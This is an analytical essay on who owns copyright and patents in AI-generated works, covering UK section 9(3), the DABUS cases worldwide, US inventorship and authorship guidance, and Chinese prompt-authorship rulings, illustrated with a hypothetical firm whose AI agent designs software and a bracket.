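More than one person may have helped arrange the creation of a computer-generated work. In *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games* (2006), an English court chose between a game's programmer and its player. Nova made Pocket Money, a coin-operated video game based on pool, and sued the makers of two rival games. The program built each image on the screen by laying pictures of balls and a cue over a picture of a table. In the High Court judgment, published by The National Archives, the judge held that if the computer had generated these images, their author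 was the programmer, a Mr Jones. He had devised the look of the game's elements and the rules for combining them, and he had written the program. The player affected what appeared by turning the cue and timing the shot, but the judge found that he contributed no artistic skill and made none of the necessary arrangements.

Nova lost its case even though it owned its images. In 2007 the Court of Appeal confirmed that a rival may write a program that emulates another, provided it copies none of the code or graphics, as Out-Law reported. This limits how far copyright could protect the parts firm, even in Britain, because a competitor who saw the control software at work could ask its own agent for a program that does the same job.

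The government thinks that the author of a general-purpose AI's response will usually be the person who typed the prompt. This may seem to conflict with Nova, since a user typing instructions to an agent resembles the player and the developer resembles Mr Jones. But the two positions are consistent if authorship depends on who determined the content. Mr Jones had designed every element that could appear on the screen, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know that a bracket firm wants cutting software.

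The owner of the parts firm did not decide the content either, since she typed only "raise profits". But she paid for the agent and set it up, and the software would not exist if she hadn't. The word "arrangements" is broad enough to cover that. Her claim seems better than the developer's, and the developer may not want the copyright anyway. OpenAI, for example, told the government that it does not claim copyright in what its models generate.

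The authorship of the second program is more doubtful. The agent created it but can't be its author under section 9(3), because an agent isn't a legal person. A court would have to treat the firm's original arrangements as covering a program its owner had never heard of, or else find that the code has no author. The British courts have rarely considered the section, and no reported ruling settles the point.

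### The proposal to repeal it

In its March 2026 report the government proposed to remove this protection while keeping copyright in works that people make with AI assistance. It argued mainly that copyright exists to encourage work that people might otherwise not produce, and that this reward may no longer be necessary for computer-generated text, which was difficult and expensive to produce in the 1980s but now costs very little. The government also noted that the United States and China, which have no such rule, attract more AI investment than Britain. This is weak evidence on its own, because those countries differ from Britain in many other ways, but it makes it hard to argue that investors depend on the protection.

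The originality requirement adds to the case for repeal. Section 9(3) applies only to original works, and the test of originality has changed since 1988. A work must now be its author's own intellectual creation and reflect personal choices, which a work without a human author could hardly do. The government, though it can't say what an original work by a machine would be, doubts that a court would treat the section as meaningless, since Parliament plainly meant it to have some effect.

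The government had consulted the public between December 2024 and February 2025. In the online survey, 78% of those who responded on this subject opposed keeping the protection, and many of them worried that machine-made works would flood the market. Most responses to the consultation as a whole came from the creative industries, and many followed template letters, so the figure is weak evidence of what businesses that use AI think. Only about a third of respondents answered a question on how repeal would affect their own organisation, and 41% of those expected some harm. The most common worry in the written answers was confusion. Some respondents preferred a shorter right of two to ten years. The government gave more weight to the lack of evidence that anybody uses the protection. The journal article *Time to repeal section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act* (2025) had already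 argued for repeal, based on the history of how lobbyists and drafters produced the section.

Section 9(3) is still in force. In June the law firm RPC's *UK Government's report on copyright and AI* (2026) described repeal as the government's preferred option. On October 13 Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the parliamentary committee on culture, wrote to a minister to ask who was now responsible for AI and copyright. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she complained that the government had yet to say what regulatory action it intends to take. She asked about deepfakes, labelling and licensing but did not mention computer-generated works.

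### The parts firm's software

The same control software has a different legal status depending on who wrote it and where.

| Writer and place | Who holds the copyright | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| An employee, in the United States | The firm | 95 years from publication or 120 from creation, whichever ends first |
| The agent alone, in the United States | Nobody | No protection |
| The agent alone, in Britain now | Probably the firm, as the arranger | 50 years from creation |
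| The agent alone, in Britain after repeal | Nobody | No protection |

The American commissioning route doesn't help either. The manual might qualify as an instructional text, one of the nine listed categories, but the agent can't sign the agreement, and after *Thaler* a signed agreement would not make up for the lack of a human author.

The firm can still run the software and charge other workshops for it. It can't use copyright to stop a customer from copying the program and passing it on, so it would have to rely on contract or secrecy. If one of its employees had rewritten parts of the code, the firm might own those parts.

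### Watching software that nobody owns

The firm uses the software on its own cutting machines and also sells it to other workshops. Without copyright, it has the same reason as before to check the settings on its own machines, because it keeps the savings in steel and pays for any ruined metal, even if others copy the code. Its income from other workshops is less secure, because customers can copy the program and stop paying. The firm then has less to gain from testing the software for machines it doesn't own, where a fault would hurt someone else.

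Copyright also lets its owner control copies. Suppose the firm discovered that one of the settings could shatter a blade. If it held the copyright, it could have made installing corrections a condition of the license, and it could ask a court to stop anyone still distributing the dangerous version. Without the copyright, it could only warn the people it knew had the program, and nobody would have the legal power to recall copies passed from workshop to workshop.

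The firm could respond by keeping the program on its own server and selling access. This might improve control, since the firm could correct the only copy for everyone at once or switch it off. But outsiders would find it harder to inspect the code for faults that a careless firm had missed.

The human authorship rule gives a firm some reason to stay involved, because its copyright claim is stronger the more its employees shape the code. But employees can shape code without checking it. An employee could reorganise the program and rewrite the on-screen text without testing a single setting. Human involvement is also not always practical at the scale on which agents work. Anthropic's agents produced 13 million lines in the Fermat project, and few firms would pay people to rework that much code just to get copyright.

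More worryingly, the rule gives a dishonest firm a reason not to keep records of its agent's work. Thaler told the Copyright Office exactly how his picture came about, and he lost. The Office generally accepts an applicant's statement that a work was made for hire unless something in its records or the application contradicts it. The parts firm might therefore succeed in registering the software as an employee's, although applicants have to disclose any substantial AI-generated material. The claim would be in danger only if the firm sued a copier who then asked which employee wrote the code, because the agent's logs would show who did. The firm, an insurer or an investigator would need the same logs to find out why a blade shattered.

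Section 9(3) creates less temptation to understate the agent's role. A British claimant can admit that the agent wrote everything, and records that tie the agent's work to the firm's account and instructions support the firm's claim that it made the arrangements for the work. The government did not consider this advantage in its case for repeal. The advantage is small, because few firms seem to rely on the section, and a duty to keep logs would achieve the same thing more directly.

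## The DABUS cases: can the owner of a machine patent what it invents?

Stephen Thaler's copyright claim was part of a larger campaign. In October and November 2018 he asked the UK patent office for patents on a food container and a flashing light that attracts attention in an emergency. His forms stated that he was not the inventor. When the office asked who was, he named DABUS (Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience), an AI system he had built. The office also asked how he had acquired the right to a patent, and he replied that he owned the machine.

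Thaler argued that the system should be treated as an inventor because it had recognised the novelty of its idea before any human did (Ireland and Lohr, *'DABUS'*). He filed matching applications around the world with the help of Ryan Abbott, a law professor at the University of Surrey. Abbott leads the Artificial Inventor Project, which brings test cases for free. According to *Thaler v Comptroller General of Patents Trade Marks and Designs* (2021), which the Court of Appeal decided, the project seeks to establish that AI systems can make inventions and that their owners can patent them. A court could accept one of these claims and reject the other, and one English judge came close to doing so.

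### Why a patent starts with an inventor

A patent lets its holder stop other people from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time, in return for publishing how it works. Under section 7 of the UK Patents Act 1977, the office may grant a patent to the inventor, defined as the "actual deviser" of the invention. It may instead grant the patent to someone, such as an employer, who owned the rights from the moment the inventor made the invention because of a legal rule or an earlier agreement. It may also grant the patent to someone who acquired the rights later, such as a company that bought them. The Act allows a grant "to no other person".

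A chain of title is the series of steps that connects an applicant to the first holder of a right. The chain has to be complete, so if A assigned an invention to B, C cannot rely on that assignment to apply. It also has to start with an inventor. Suppose an employee of the parts firm designs the new bracket as part of her normal duties. The firm can apply for the patent because she devised the bracket and the Act gives her employer what she devises at work. If the firm's AI agent designs the same bracket, the firm has no inventor through whom it can claim the patent.

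Thaler accepted that DABUS could not sell or assign anything to him, because a machine cannot make a contract. He relied instead on the category that covers employers, who own the rights to an employee's invention from the start, without needing a transfer. He argued that the doctrine of accession put him in the same position. On his argument, he owned what the machine produced because he owned the machine, just as a farmer who owns a cow owns its calf.

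The office stopped the applications under a separate part of the Act, section 13. It gives an applicant sixteen months to file a statement identifying the person he believes to be the inventor. If he isn't the inventor himself, he must also indicate how he acquired the right to a patent. If he does not meet these requirements, the office treats the application as withdrawn.

### The High Court on ownership and control

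A hearing officer ruled against Thaler in December 2019, and Mr Justice Marcus Smith dismissed his appeal to the High Court on September 21, 2020. The judge accepted that the owner of a fruit tree generally owns the fruit, but he found no equivalent rule for patents and called Thaler's claim to title hopeless.

Matulionyte and Lee (2022), in *Copyright in AI-generated works*, read the judgment as more generous to owners. They think the judge suggested that the owner of an AI system should own the inventions it generates. They recommend this "AI-owner approach" for copyright too, because it would give firms more certainty than deciding case by case whether the developer or the user contributed more.

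One of the passages they quote counts against their reading. In it, the judge considered what would follow if, "contrary to my conclusion", owning DABUS were enough to give Thaler the patent rights. A court would then have to spell out which forms of ownership or control were sufficient. According to Slaughter and May's *AI and the fight for inventorship*, the judge did not regard it as improper for the owner and controller of a machine to argue that he is himself the actual deviser. Thaler had refused to make that argument, which would have let him claim the patent as an inventor rather than by accession.

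The remark about control raises a problem that did not arise in the DABUS cases. Thaler created the machine, owned it and set it to work, so no one else had a competing claim. With a rented agent, the AI-owner approach would presumably give the bracket to the developer that runs the system, and the parts firm would need a contract to get it back. Matulionyte and Lee accept that users who want to exploit the output commercially would have to bargain for it. They also describe a Chinese copyright case, *Feilin v Baidu*, in which the Beijing Internet Court suggested the opposite. The court thought that the user of a legal database had more reason than the developer to use and circulate the report the database generated, and that the developer had already earned its licence fee.

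### A divided Court of Appeal

All three judges of the Court of Appeal agreed in September 2021 that an inventor must be a person, but they disagreed about what the patent office should do when an applicant honestly believes there was no human inventor.

Lord Justice Birss, who dissented, based his answer on the history of the rules. The Statute of Monopolies of 1623 allowed patents for the "true and first inventor", a phrase that also covered someone who brought an idea into the country. The Patents Act 1949 let people other than the inventor apply, but only with the inventor's written assent. A committee that reviewed the system in 1970 heard that employers could not always tell whose assent they needed, and that they might lose the patent through an honest mistake. The 1977 Act therefore required applicants only to state who they believed the inventor was, and left disputes about ownership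 to people who claimed the patent for themselves.

On this view, the office should not have judged whether Thaler owned the invention. He had honestly stated what he believed, and the basis he gave for his claim would entitle him to a patent if it was right in law. Birss reasoned that although only a person can be an inventor, an invention need not have an inventor, so the office could grant the patent without naming one. Birss accepted that nobody might ever test Thaler's claim to own the invention, since no one else obviously had a better claim, but he thought Parliament had chosen that consequence.

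Birss also imagined a burglar who breaks into Thaler's office, reads DABUS's description of the invention and files an application in his own name. The patent office would grant the burglar a fully valid patent, but Thaler could sue him for breach of confidence. Birss thought it would be odd if a court could hold that the burglar had wronged Thaler but not that Thaler had the better claim to the patent. He did not decide the point, but he saw no insurmountable barrier to a rule that gave Thaler the right to apply.

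Lord Justice Arnold and Lady Justice Elisabeth Laing formed the majority. Arnold agreed that the office should not investigate whether an applicant's statements are true. But the form asks for a person, and Thaler had deliberately named something that was not one, so the office could reject his answer without any investigation. Laing distinguished an applicant who cannot identify the inventor from one who insists that no person invented the thing, because by his own account section 7 does not cover the second applicant's case.

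Arnold also partly answered the burglar example. In an Australian case, *Franklin v Giddins*, a thief cut twigs from an orchard to grow the owner's unique variety of nectarine. The owner recovered the wood grown from the stolen twigs because the thief had taken a trade secret. The owner did not have to show that he owned the genetic information in the twigs. A court could protect Thaler's secrets in the same way without deciding that the invention was his property. It would still have to decide what to do with the burglar's patent, and Birss has the stronger argument on that question.

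### The Supreme Court's answer

The UK Supreme Court ended this part of the litigation on December 20, 2023, in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks*. Lord Kitchin, writing for all five justices, held that sections 7 and 13 can only be read to mean that an inventor is a natural person (a human being), and that anyone else who wants the patent must claim through that person. Since there was no inventor, Thaler had no one to claim through.

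Thaler had argued that the inventions were the fruits of a machine he had designed to produce them, and that he was the first to possess them. Kitchin rejected the argument for two reasons. First, DABUS had never been an inventor, so Thaler could not acquire an inventor's rights through accession. Second, the doctrine concerns "new tangible property produced by existing tangible property", such as a calf from a cow, whereas DABUS had produced ideas for devices and descriptions of how to make them. Kitchin saw no principled basis for extending accession to these.

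Kitchin then disagreed with Birss about section 13. He accepted that Parliament had made the section easy to satisfy, so that an applicant would not lose a patent over a genuine mistake. But Thaler had made no mistake about the facts. Even if his account was true, owning DABUS did not give him the right to a patent, and the office could say so without investigating anything.

### Does it matter that nobody can touch an invention?

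The Supreme Court said little about why accession should apply only to tangible things, and adopted the Court of Appeal's reasons. Arnold had found them in William Blackstone's eighteenth-century account of English law, where every example of accession is physical. Whoever has exclusive possession of a cow, for instance, can generally keep exclusive possession of its calf. An invention is different because any number of people can use it at once, so possessing the machine does not bring exclusive possession of the invention. Arnold also gave the example of a photograph taken with a borrowed camera, where the photographer may own the copyright but the camera's owner does not.

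The distinction between tangible and intangible things does not fully explain accession. The doctrine already covers bank interest, and in a modern bank neither the deposit nor the interest is a physical object. A pound of interest in one person's account is not also in anyone else's, so Arnold's point about exclusive possession fits bank interest better than Kitchin's point about tangibility.

The objection about exclusive possession does not fully defeat Thaler's claim, because he was asking for the right to apply for a patent, not for control of an idea. Only one person or group can be entitled to that right as against everyone who learned of the invention from the same source, and its holder can transfer it. In these respects, the right is much more like a calf, which belongs to the cow's owner, than the invention is.

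The more convincing objection is that the right to apply for a patent exists only because Parliament created it in section 7, and section 7 starts with a human deviser. A calf, by contrast, exists whether or not the law says who owns it. Arnold made a version of this point when he called modern patent law almost entirely a creature of statute.

The photograph supports this reading. As Arnold noted, the Copyright Act 1956 gave the copyright to the owner of the film, even if someone else owned the camera. Parliament could therefore attach an intangible right to the ownership of a physical thing when it wanted to. It did something similar for computer-generated works in section 9(3), but it has never done so for machine-made inventions.

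According to AIPPI's *AI as an Inventor of Patents*, Thaler also relied on the rules in Japan's Civil Code about who may take the fruits of a thing. The Intellectual Property High Court rejected the claim because DABUS was not a tangible thing that he could possess and own. This reasoning could apply more widely than that of the English judges, who objected to the nature of the output. Every AI agent is software, so anything it produces, even a physical object, might fall outside the fruits rule.

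Under the English rule, accession gives the parts firm ownership of its brackets but not of their shape, so a rival who buys one may make as many copies as it likes.

### Australia's brief exception

An Australian judge had accepted the argument that the English courts rejected. On July 30, 2021, Justice Beach of the Federal Court ruled that an AI system could be an inventor under the Patents Act 1990. The Act does not define "inventor", and he thought the word could describe a thing that invents, much as "dishwasher" can describe a machine that washes dishes.

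Beach then had to explain how Thaler acquired the invention. Australian law allows a patent for someone who "derives title to the invention from the inventor", and Beach held that the inventor need not have owned the invention or signed it over. Thaler owned and operated DABUS, so he possessed what it made from the start. Beach compared this to owning the young of one's animals or the crops from one's land. His ruling is the clearest example of a court applying accession to an invention.

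On April 13, 2022, less than nine months after Beach's decision, the Full Court of the Federal Court reversed it, holding that only a natural person can be an inventor and that no one is entitled to a patent unless the applicant can identify such a person. On this reading, title must come from a human who held it, whereas Beach had taken "derives" to refer to where the invention came from. The Full Court's reading better fits a system in which the inventor is the first person entitled to the patent. Australia's High Court refused to hear a further appeal that November, and Managing IP's *Australia's top court kills DABUS and landmark AI inventor ruling* reported that this ended the application.

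### Refusals in most countries, and one grant

The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit decided the American case, *Thaler v. Vidal*, on August 5, 2022. Since 2011 the US Patent Act has defined an inventor as an "individual". The court took that word to mean a human being, as it usually does in American statutes, so it did not need to consider Thaler's policy arguments. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2023. In the copyright case, the D.C. Circuit had no comparable definition to work from.

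The European Patent Office refused the applications in January 2020, and its Legal Board of Appeal agreed in December 2021 that an inventor must have legal capacity. New Zealand's patent office and High Court reached the same result.

South Africa did grant a patent in July 2021 that named DABUS as the inventor. Its patent office does not carry out substantive examination, so no official checks whether an invention is new or inventive. The grant shows only that the paperwork was acceptable, not how a South African court would rule.

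Japan's Intellectual Property High Court held on January 30, 2025 that the patent statute provides only for inventions by natural persons, as Nagashima Ohno & Tsunematsu's *AI Update* explains. The Supreme Court dismissed Thaler's final appeal on March 4, 2026, according to SOFTIC, Japan's Software Information Center. In South Korea, the Seoul High Court ruled against him on May 16, 2024, according to Kangxin's *High Court Reaffirms Artificial Intelligence*.

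Canada's decision most clearly separates the question of inventorship from that of entitlement. *Canadian Patent Appeal Board Says AI Cannot Be an Inventor* (Gilbert's LLP) reports that the board found no valid inventor, and also found that Thaler had no entitlement because no valid inventor had assigned him anything. *DABUS Down, Not Done* (Lenczner Slaght, 2025) reports that he appealed to the Federal Court on December 5, 2025. It is unclear how his Indian application ended.

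| Jurisdiction | Date and body | Result | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | July 2021, patent office | Granted | Office does not examine the substance |
| European Patent Office | December 21, 2021, Legal Board of Appeal | Refused | Inventor must have legal capacity |
| Australia | April 13, 2022, Full Federal Court; final in November 2022 | Refused, after a win in July 2021 | Only a natural person can be an inventor, and no one has title without one |
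| United States | August 5, 2022, Federal Circuit; final in April 2023 | Refused | "Individual" means a human being |
| New Zealand | 2023, High Court | Refused | The "actual deviser" must be a natural person |
| United Kingdom | December 20, 2023, Supreme Court | Refused | No human inventor, and owning the machine gives no right to a patent |
| South Korea | May 16, 2024, Seoul High Court | Refused | Only a natural person can be an inventor |
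| Canada | June 5, 2025, Patent Appeal Board | Refused; Thaler appealed | No valid inventor and no title from one |
| Japan | March 4, 2026, Supreme Court | Refused | The statute covers only inventions by natural persons |

The British litigation may not be over. NIPC Law's *The Return of DABUS* (2025) describes a further application that Thaler filed in 2019 under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, a system for starting applications in many countries at once. It entered the British system in 2021 and was back in dispute in 2025. Birss had observed that section 13 works differently for applications made by this route, because a separate provision of the Act applies. The meaning of "inventor" would stay the same, so Thaler's chances look poor.

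### Whether the law should change

When Thaler lost in the High Court, Abbott said that patent law needed review if it did not protect AI-generated inventions (IPWatchdog, *UK Judge Upholds Refusal of DABUS Patents*, 2020). The main argument for changing the law is that patents on these inventions would encourage investment. Thaler told the US Supreme Court that refusing them weakens the patent system's power to encourage innovation, according to ThePrint, an Indian news site. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig and other academics supported him in a brief warning that billions of dollars of investment were at risk.

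A firm may spend less on an agent that designs brackets if competitors can copy every bracket. The D.C. Circuit's reply in the copyright case, that a machine does not respond to incentives, doesn't address this problem, because the firm pays for the machine. A patent also requires its owner to publish the invention, so a firm that can't get one has more reason to keep its discoveries secret where it can.

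There are good replies to this argument. Patents raise prices and block other people's work, which is worth tolerating only if the invention would not have appeared otherwise. If agents make inventing cheap, many inventions will appear anyway, as the UK government argued about computer-generated text. A few large firms could also use agents to claim whole fields of minor improvements before anyone else. And the prediction of lost investment assumes that firms can't now patent inventions made with AI, which is often untrue. Lambert (2023) notes in *The Supreme Court's Judgment in DABUS* that drug companies already analyse enormous datasets to find new uses for known medicines. In such cases, a court may treat the machine as a sophisticated tool and its owner as the inventor.

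The second argument from Abbott's side, about honesty, is harder to answer. Birss pointed out that if Thaler had named himself as inventor, the office would have taken his word and granted the patents. The DABUS rulings therefore tempt applicants to understate the machine's part, as American copyright law does. The temptation is probably stronger with patents, because a patent can stop even a rival who had the same idea independently.

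Legislators could remove the temptation without treating machines as inventors. On Birss's approach, the applicant would leave the inventor's name blank, explain that a machine had produced the invention, and state on the public register how he claimed to own it. Everyone could then see which person or firm claimed the invention. This seems a better reform than naming DABUS as the inventor, since a machine can't use or waive an inventor's rights or answer questions about them. Parliament would still have to decide whether the owner or the user of a rented system should get the patent, and whether such patents are worth having at all.

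Examiners would not need a new test for these inventions. To be patentable, an invention must not be obvious to an imaginary skilled person, so what went on in the real inventor's mind makes no difference. The test could become harder to pass once ordinary designers all use agents, because a bracket that any agent would suggest would begin to look obvious. Lambert expects governments to want an international agreement before they change the law, and the Japanese judges also left the matter to legislators.

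### What the courts took for granted

None of these rulings establishes that DABUS invented anything. For the appeal, the UK office did not dispute that the machine had devised the products, that they were potentially patentable, or that Thaler had built and owned the machine and set it to work. The office had not yet searched for earlier products like them. Kitchin emphasised that nobody had investigated whether DABUS created the inventions, and that the judges had decided the case by assuming Thaler's account was correct.

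There are reasons to doubt that DABUS made the inventions on its own. In 2021 a committee of European patent attorneys complained that the applications did not explain how DABUS had arrived at the inventions, and called its contribution apparently spurious. *KIPO vs DABUS Outcome of 2nd Trial* (2024), a blog post by the patent information company WIPS, reports that the Korean court saw a significant human contribution in the process. That is only one commercial summary of the ruling, but it conflicts with the premise of Thaler's test case, which required that no human had contributed to the inventions.

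The legal conclusions do not depend on whether his story is true. Courts decided what follows if a machine invents something alone, and in nearly every country no one can patent the invention. That question has become more practical since 2018. An agent that is told only to "raise profits" and returns a new bracket may come closer to inventing alone than DABUS ever did.

Kitchin added that the outcome "might well have been different" if Thaler had claimed that he was the inventor and had used DABUS as a tool. Courts in Switzerland and Germany have since allowed applications to proceed with Thaler named as the inventor. The parts firm's owner could also try naming herself as the inventor of the bracket, but she would have to explain what she had devised.

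## How much a person must contribute to own the result

The contribution the firm's owner would have to explain depends on where she applies and what she wants to own. For an American patent, she must have formed the idea of the bracket in her own mind, though German and Swiss judges have accepted much less. For an American copyright in the drawing or the software, she must have determined the lines or the code, not just had the idea. Chinese courts are more willing to count her instructions to the agent, if she kept a record of them.

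### Conception

American courts say conception happens when an inventor forms a definite and lasting idea of the whole invention in working form. She needs a specific solution, not just a goal or a research plan, and it must be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill could build it without long experiments. She must also be able to describe it in detail, because otherwise she can't prove that she had it.

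The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) applies this test whether or not anyone used AI. Its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*, published on November 28, 2025, states this position and withdraws the February 2024 guidance, which relied on *Pannu v. Iolab* (1998), a case about joint inventorship. Under *Pannu*, each person must contribute significantly to conceiving the invention or making it work. The contribution must be significant relative to the whole invention and do more than explain what was already known.

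In 2024 the USPTO applied these questions to designers working alone with AI, as if the AI were a human collaborator. It now applies them only to teams of people, because a machine can't be a joint inventor. It compares AI systems to laboratory equipment, software and research databases, and it cites old cases in which inventors could use other people's services and ideas without sharing the patent. In one, about Samuel Morse's telegraph, the court thought it made no difference whether Morse had learned what he needed from books or from talking to scientists.

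The USPTO's new guidance is worse on paper for a lone designer who uses AI. In 2024 she needed to contribute a significant share of the conception, and now she needs to contribute all of it, because no other person can supply the rest. But she is probably better off in practice, because the USPTO presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors, and the new guidance prescribes rejection only for applications that name an AI system or another nonhuman.

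The guidance leaves the usual case open. Suppose the agent sends the firm's owner a finished drawing, and she studies it until she can describe every bend. She now has a definite idea of the complete invention. If conception only requires having that idea, she qualifies as an inventor, and so would anyone else at the firm who read the drawing carefully. She doesn't qualify if conception requires coming up with the idea herself.

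Between people, courts take the stricter view: someone who learns of an invention from the person who devised it is not its inventor. The USPTO's remarks on plant patents support the same view. Even when AI helped, a breeder must have contributed to creating the new plant, and it is not enough to notice that the plant is unusual and propagate it. A court would probably require the same of someone claiming a bracket, though none has yet had to decide.

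### The German and Swiss exceptions

On June 11, 2024, the German Federal Court of Justice accepted a version of Thaler's application for his food container that named him as the inventor and noted that he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention. It rejected versions that named DABUS as the inventor or named no inventor. It also rejected a version that named Thaler but added to the description that DABUS had created the invention, because that sentence cast doubt on whether Thaler was the inventor and the rules did not allow him to add it at that stage.

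The judges held that an inventor's contribution need not be inventive in itself but must have significantly influenced the overall success, which excludes trivial help and work done on someone else's instructions. They did not decide whether making or owning the AI system is enough. Lawyers disagree about whether it is, or whether an inventor must do something closer to the result, such as training the system for the purpose, starting the search or choosing among the designs it proposes. The judges found that some human contribution will always exist, because no known system looks for technical solutions without any human preparation or influence. An applicant may therefore name a person even if the applicant believes that the AI did most of the work, and the patent office does not generally check.

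Patent attorney Malte Köllner argues in JUVE Patent's *You can file patent applications on AI-assisted inventions* that someone who gives an AI system a suitable problem can be named as the inventor of whatever solution it finds.

The German approach ensures that a patent has an inventor, because every agent has a human being somewhere behind it, but it doesn't settle which person that is. With a rented agent, there are too many candidates. The developer's engineers trained the model, another company may have adapted it for machining, and the owner of the parts firm started the run. All of them could point to something on the court's list of possible contributions.

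In ruling B-2532/2024 of June 26, 2025, the Swiss Federal Administrative Court gave a little more guidance. According to its press release, *Artificial Intelligence is not an inventor* (2025), a person counts as the inventor if she contributes substantially to the AI's processing of data, recognises the outcome as a patentable invention and applies for the patent. The Swiss patent office had rejected Thaler as inventor because it thought owning the system was not enough. But according to *AI cannot be an inventor* (Züst, Ling and colleagues, 2025), the court found that he had also trained DABUS, supplied its data, received the output and judged it patentable. The court set no minimum, though it indicated that several contributions along the way would usually be enough. Its judgment was open to appeal.

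So Thaler, who had insisted for years that no human devised the container, became its inventor in Switzerland, which he had requested as a fallback. The British judges had assumed his account was true, but the Swiss judges thought that current AI systems cannot find and solve a technical problem without human intervention. This premise is weak for a ruling that people will apply to agents. An agent told to "raise profits" that notices the firm is wasting steel and designs a lighter bracket has found both the problem and the solution. The abstract of *Inventorship and IP after Knowledge-Creating AI*, a talk from PhilTech Talks, describes a general pattern in which courts formally keep the requirement of a human inventor while the human's part becomes nominal.

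### What a prompt controls

Copyright protects expression, such as particular words, lines or code, but not ideas. In its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone do not give users enough control over the expression to make them its authors, at least with the technology available in January 2025. The user supplies ideas, and the system determines how to express them. The Office's example was a generated picture of a cat in glasses smoking a pipe and reading a newspaper. The prompt did not specify the cat's breed, pose or expression, or ask for the human hand that holds up the newspaper.

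Prompting an AI repeatedly doesn't make a person the owner of the result. The U.S. Copyright Office compared it to "re-rolling" dice, which gives the user more outputs to choose from but no more control over any of them. A person who puts in her own sketch keeps her rights in whatever part of it remains visible in the output. She can also own her creative changes to the output, or her creative arrangement of several outputs.

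In *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI*, Sookman (2025) argues that the Office went too far. Copyright can protect an original combination of ideas, and it can protect a novel's plot and structure even from a copier who changes every sentence. A detailed plot in a prompt might therefore be protectable, and an output that follows the plot would include that protectable material. Sookman also sees no reason to rule out authorship by someone who rejects outputs until one is right. An article in the National Law Review makes a similar point using the example of Jackson Pollock, whose paintings depended on accidents he chose to keep.

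The plot argument is stronger than the Pollock comparison, because Pollock threw the paint himself and decided what to do after each throw. The plot argument would help a novelist with a long outline, but not the parts firm, whose two-word instruction has no plot or structure.

The Office accepted that AI systems might one day follow a user's instructions so closely that the systems' contribution becomes mechanical. The trend with agents is in the other direction, because people use them in order to specify less.

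### *Allen v. Perlmutter*

Jason Allen is challenging the Office's view in federal court in Colorado. His picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, made largely with the image generator Midjourney, won the digital art competition at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. Unlike Thaler, who credited the machine, Allen says he is the author.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the Office's account of the case. Allen entered prompts at least 624 times, and each time Midjourney produced a grid of four images. He chose one, asked for variations on it, chose again, touched up the result in Photoshop and enlarged it. He applied for registration on September 21, 2022, as sole author, and did not mention AI. The Office found out from news coverage of the picture. When it asked for the prompts, Allen would only describe them in general terms.

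The Office saw some new creative work in Allen's edits and offered to register them if he disclaimed the rest. He declined, lost two requests for reconsideration and sued in September 2024.

The Office's lawyers cite disputes between people to show that giving instructions does not make someone an author. In *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), a woman who described her company's needs to programmers but did none of the coding was not an author of the program. In another case, a builder who gave a draftsman a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan and approved the finished drawings was not an author either. A man who assembled maps and directed a printer in detail did qualify, because the printer only had to carry out his design. The parts firm's owner is in a worse position than the woman in *S.O.S.* because she, unlike the owner, knew that she wanted software.

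Allen may still win, but the court will review the Office's factual findings with some deference, and his decision to withhold the prompts makes it hard for him to show how closely they determined the picture. The law firm McBrayer expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of 2026. The case was still pending when Romano Law published *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* on July 7, 2026, and no decision appears to have followed.

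*A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports a newer dispute over who, if anyone, can claim Tung Tung Sahur, an internet character that looks like a cartoon stick. Its creator made it with seven prompts. If the Copyright Office is right, using 624 prompts instead would have made no legal difference.

### China's demand for records

The Beijing Internet Court took a different view of prompts in *Li v. Liu* (November 2023). Li had made a picture of a young woman with the image generator Stable Diffusion, and Liu had used it without permission to illustrate a poem online. The court awarded Li 500 yuan and held that he was the author because he had chosen and ordered the prompts, set the parameters and adjusted them until the picture suited him. The judges found that those choices reflected his own aesthetic judgment.

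Other Chinese claimants have lost. A court in Zhangjiagang refused to protect Midjourney pictures of butterfly-shaped children's chairs because the designer could not reproduce the pictures or provide original records of how they were made. In 2025 the Beijing Internet Court itself rejected a claim to a picture of a cat pendant. The claimant had offered only a later reconstruction of how the picture might have been generated.

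These rulings conflict less than they appear to. Chinese judges accept that prompting can be creative, but they expect the claimant to prove it with records made at the time. Allen would probably have lost in Beijing too, because he refused to show his prompts.

### The bracket, three ways

The people at the parts firm could have contributed more or less to the bracket's design. In the original story, the owner types "raise profits" and the agent returns a finished design. In a second version, the agent offers twelve designs and the owner picks one. In a third, a designer at the firm finds that its press cracks the metal at the inside corner of the agent's bracket, so she widens the bend and adds a rib.

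Copyright matters less here than patents. It can cover the drawing, but it doesn't stop a rival from making the bracket the drawing shows.

| What the person did | US patent | German patent | Swiss patent | US copyright in the drawing | Chinese copyright in the drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set a goal | No | Possible | Doubtful | No | Unlikely |
| Chose one of twelve designs | Doubtful | Probable | Probable | No | Possible, with records |
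| Reworked one design | Yes, for the reworked version | Yes | Yes | Her changes only | Probable, with records |

Under the American test, a general goal such as "raise profits" is not a sufficient contribution. The German patent office would probably accept the application, because the owner started the process and the office would not ask how much she influenced the result. Köllner's reading, however, requires her to have posed a suitable problem, and she never mentioned brackets. A Swiss court might count the company files she gave the agent as data, but she did not train it, and she recognised the invention only if she saw that the bracket was new.

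She contributes judgment by choosing among the twelve designs. The German court named selection as a contribution that might count, and the Swiss court gave weight to recognising a good result. An American court would probably object that each design was complete before she saw it. The Copyright Office would treat her choice as accepting the machine's expression.

Reworking the agent's design is the only option that is reasonably safe everywhere, because the designer devised the rib and the wider bend and can explain why the bracket needs them. In the United States her patent should cover only brackets with those features, so competitors could still make the agent's plain version if they can make it without cracks.

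### An algorithm whose authors credit the machine

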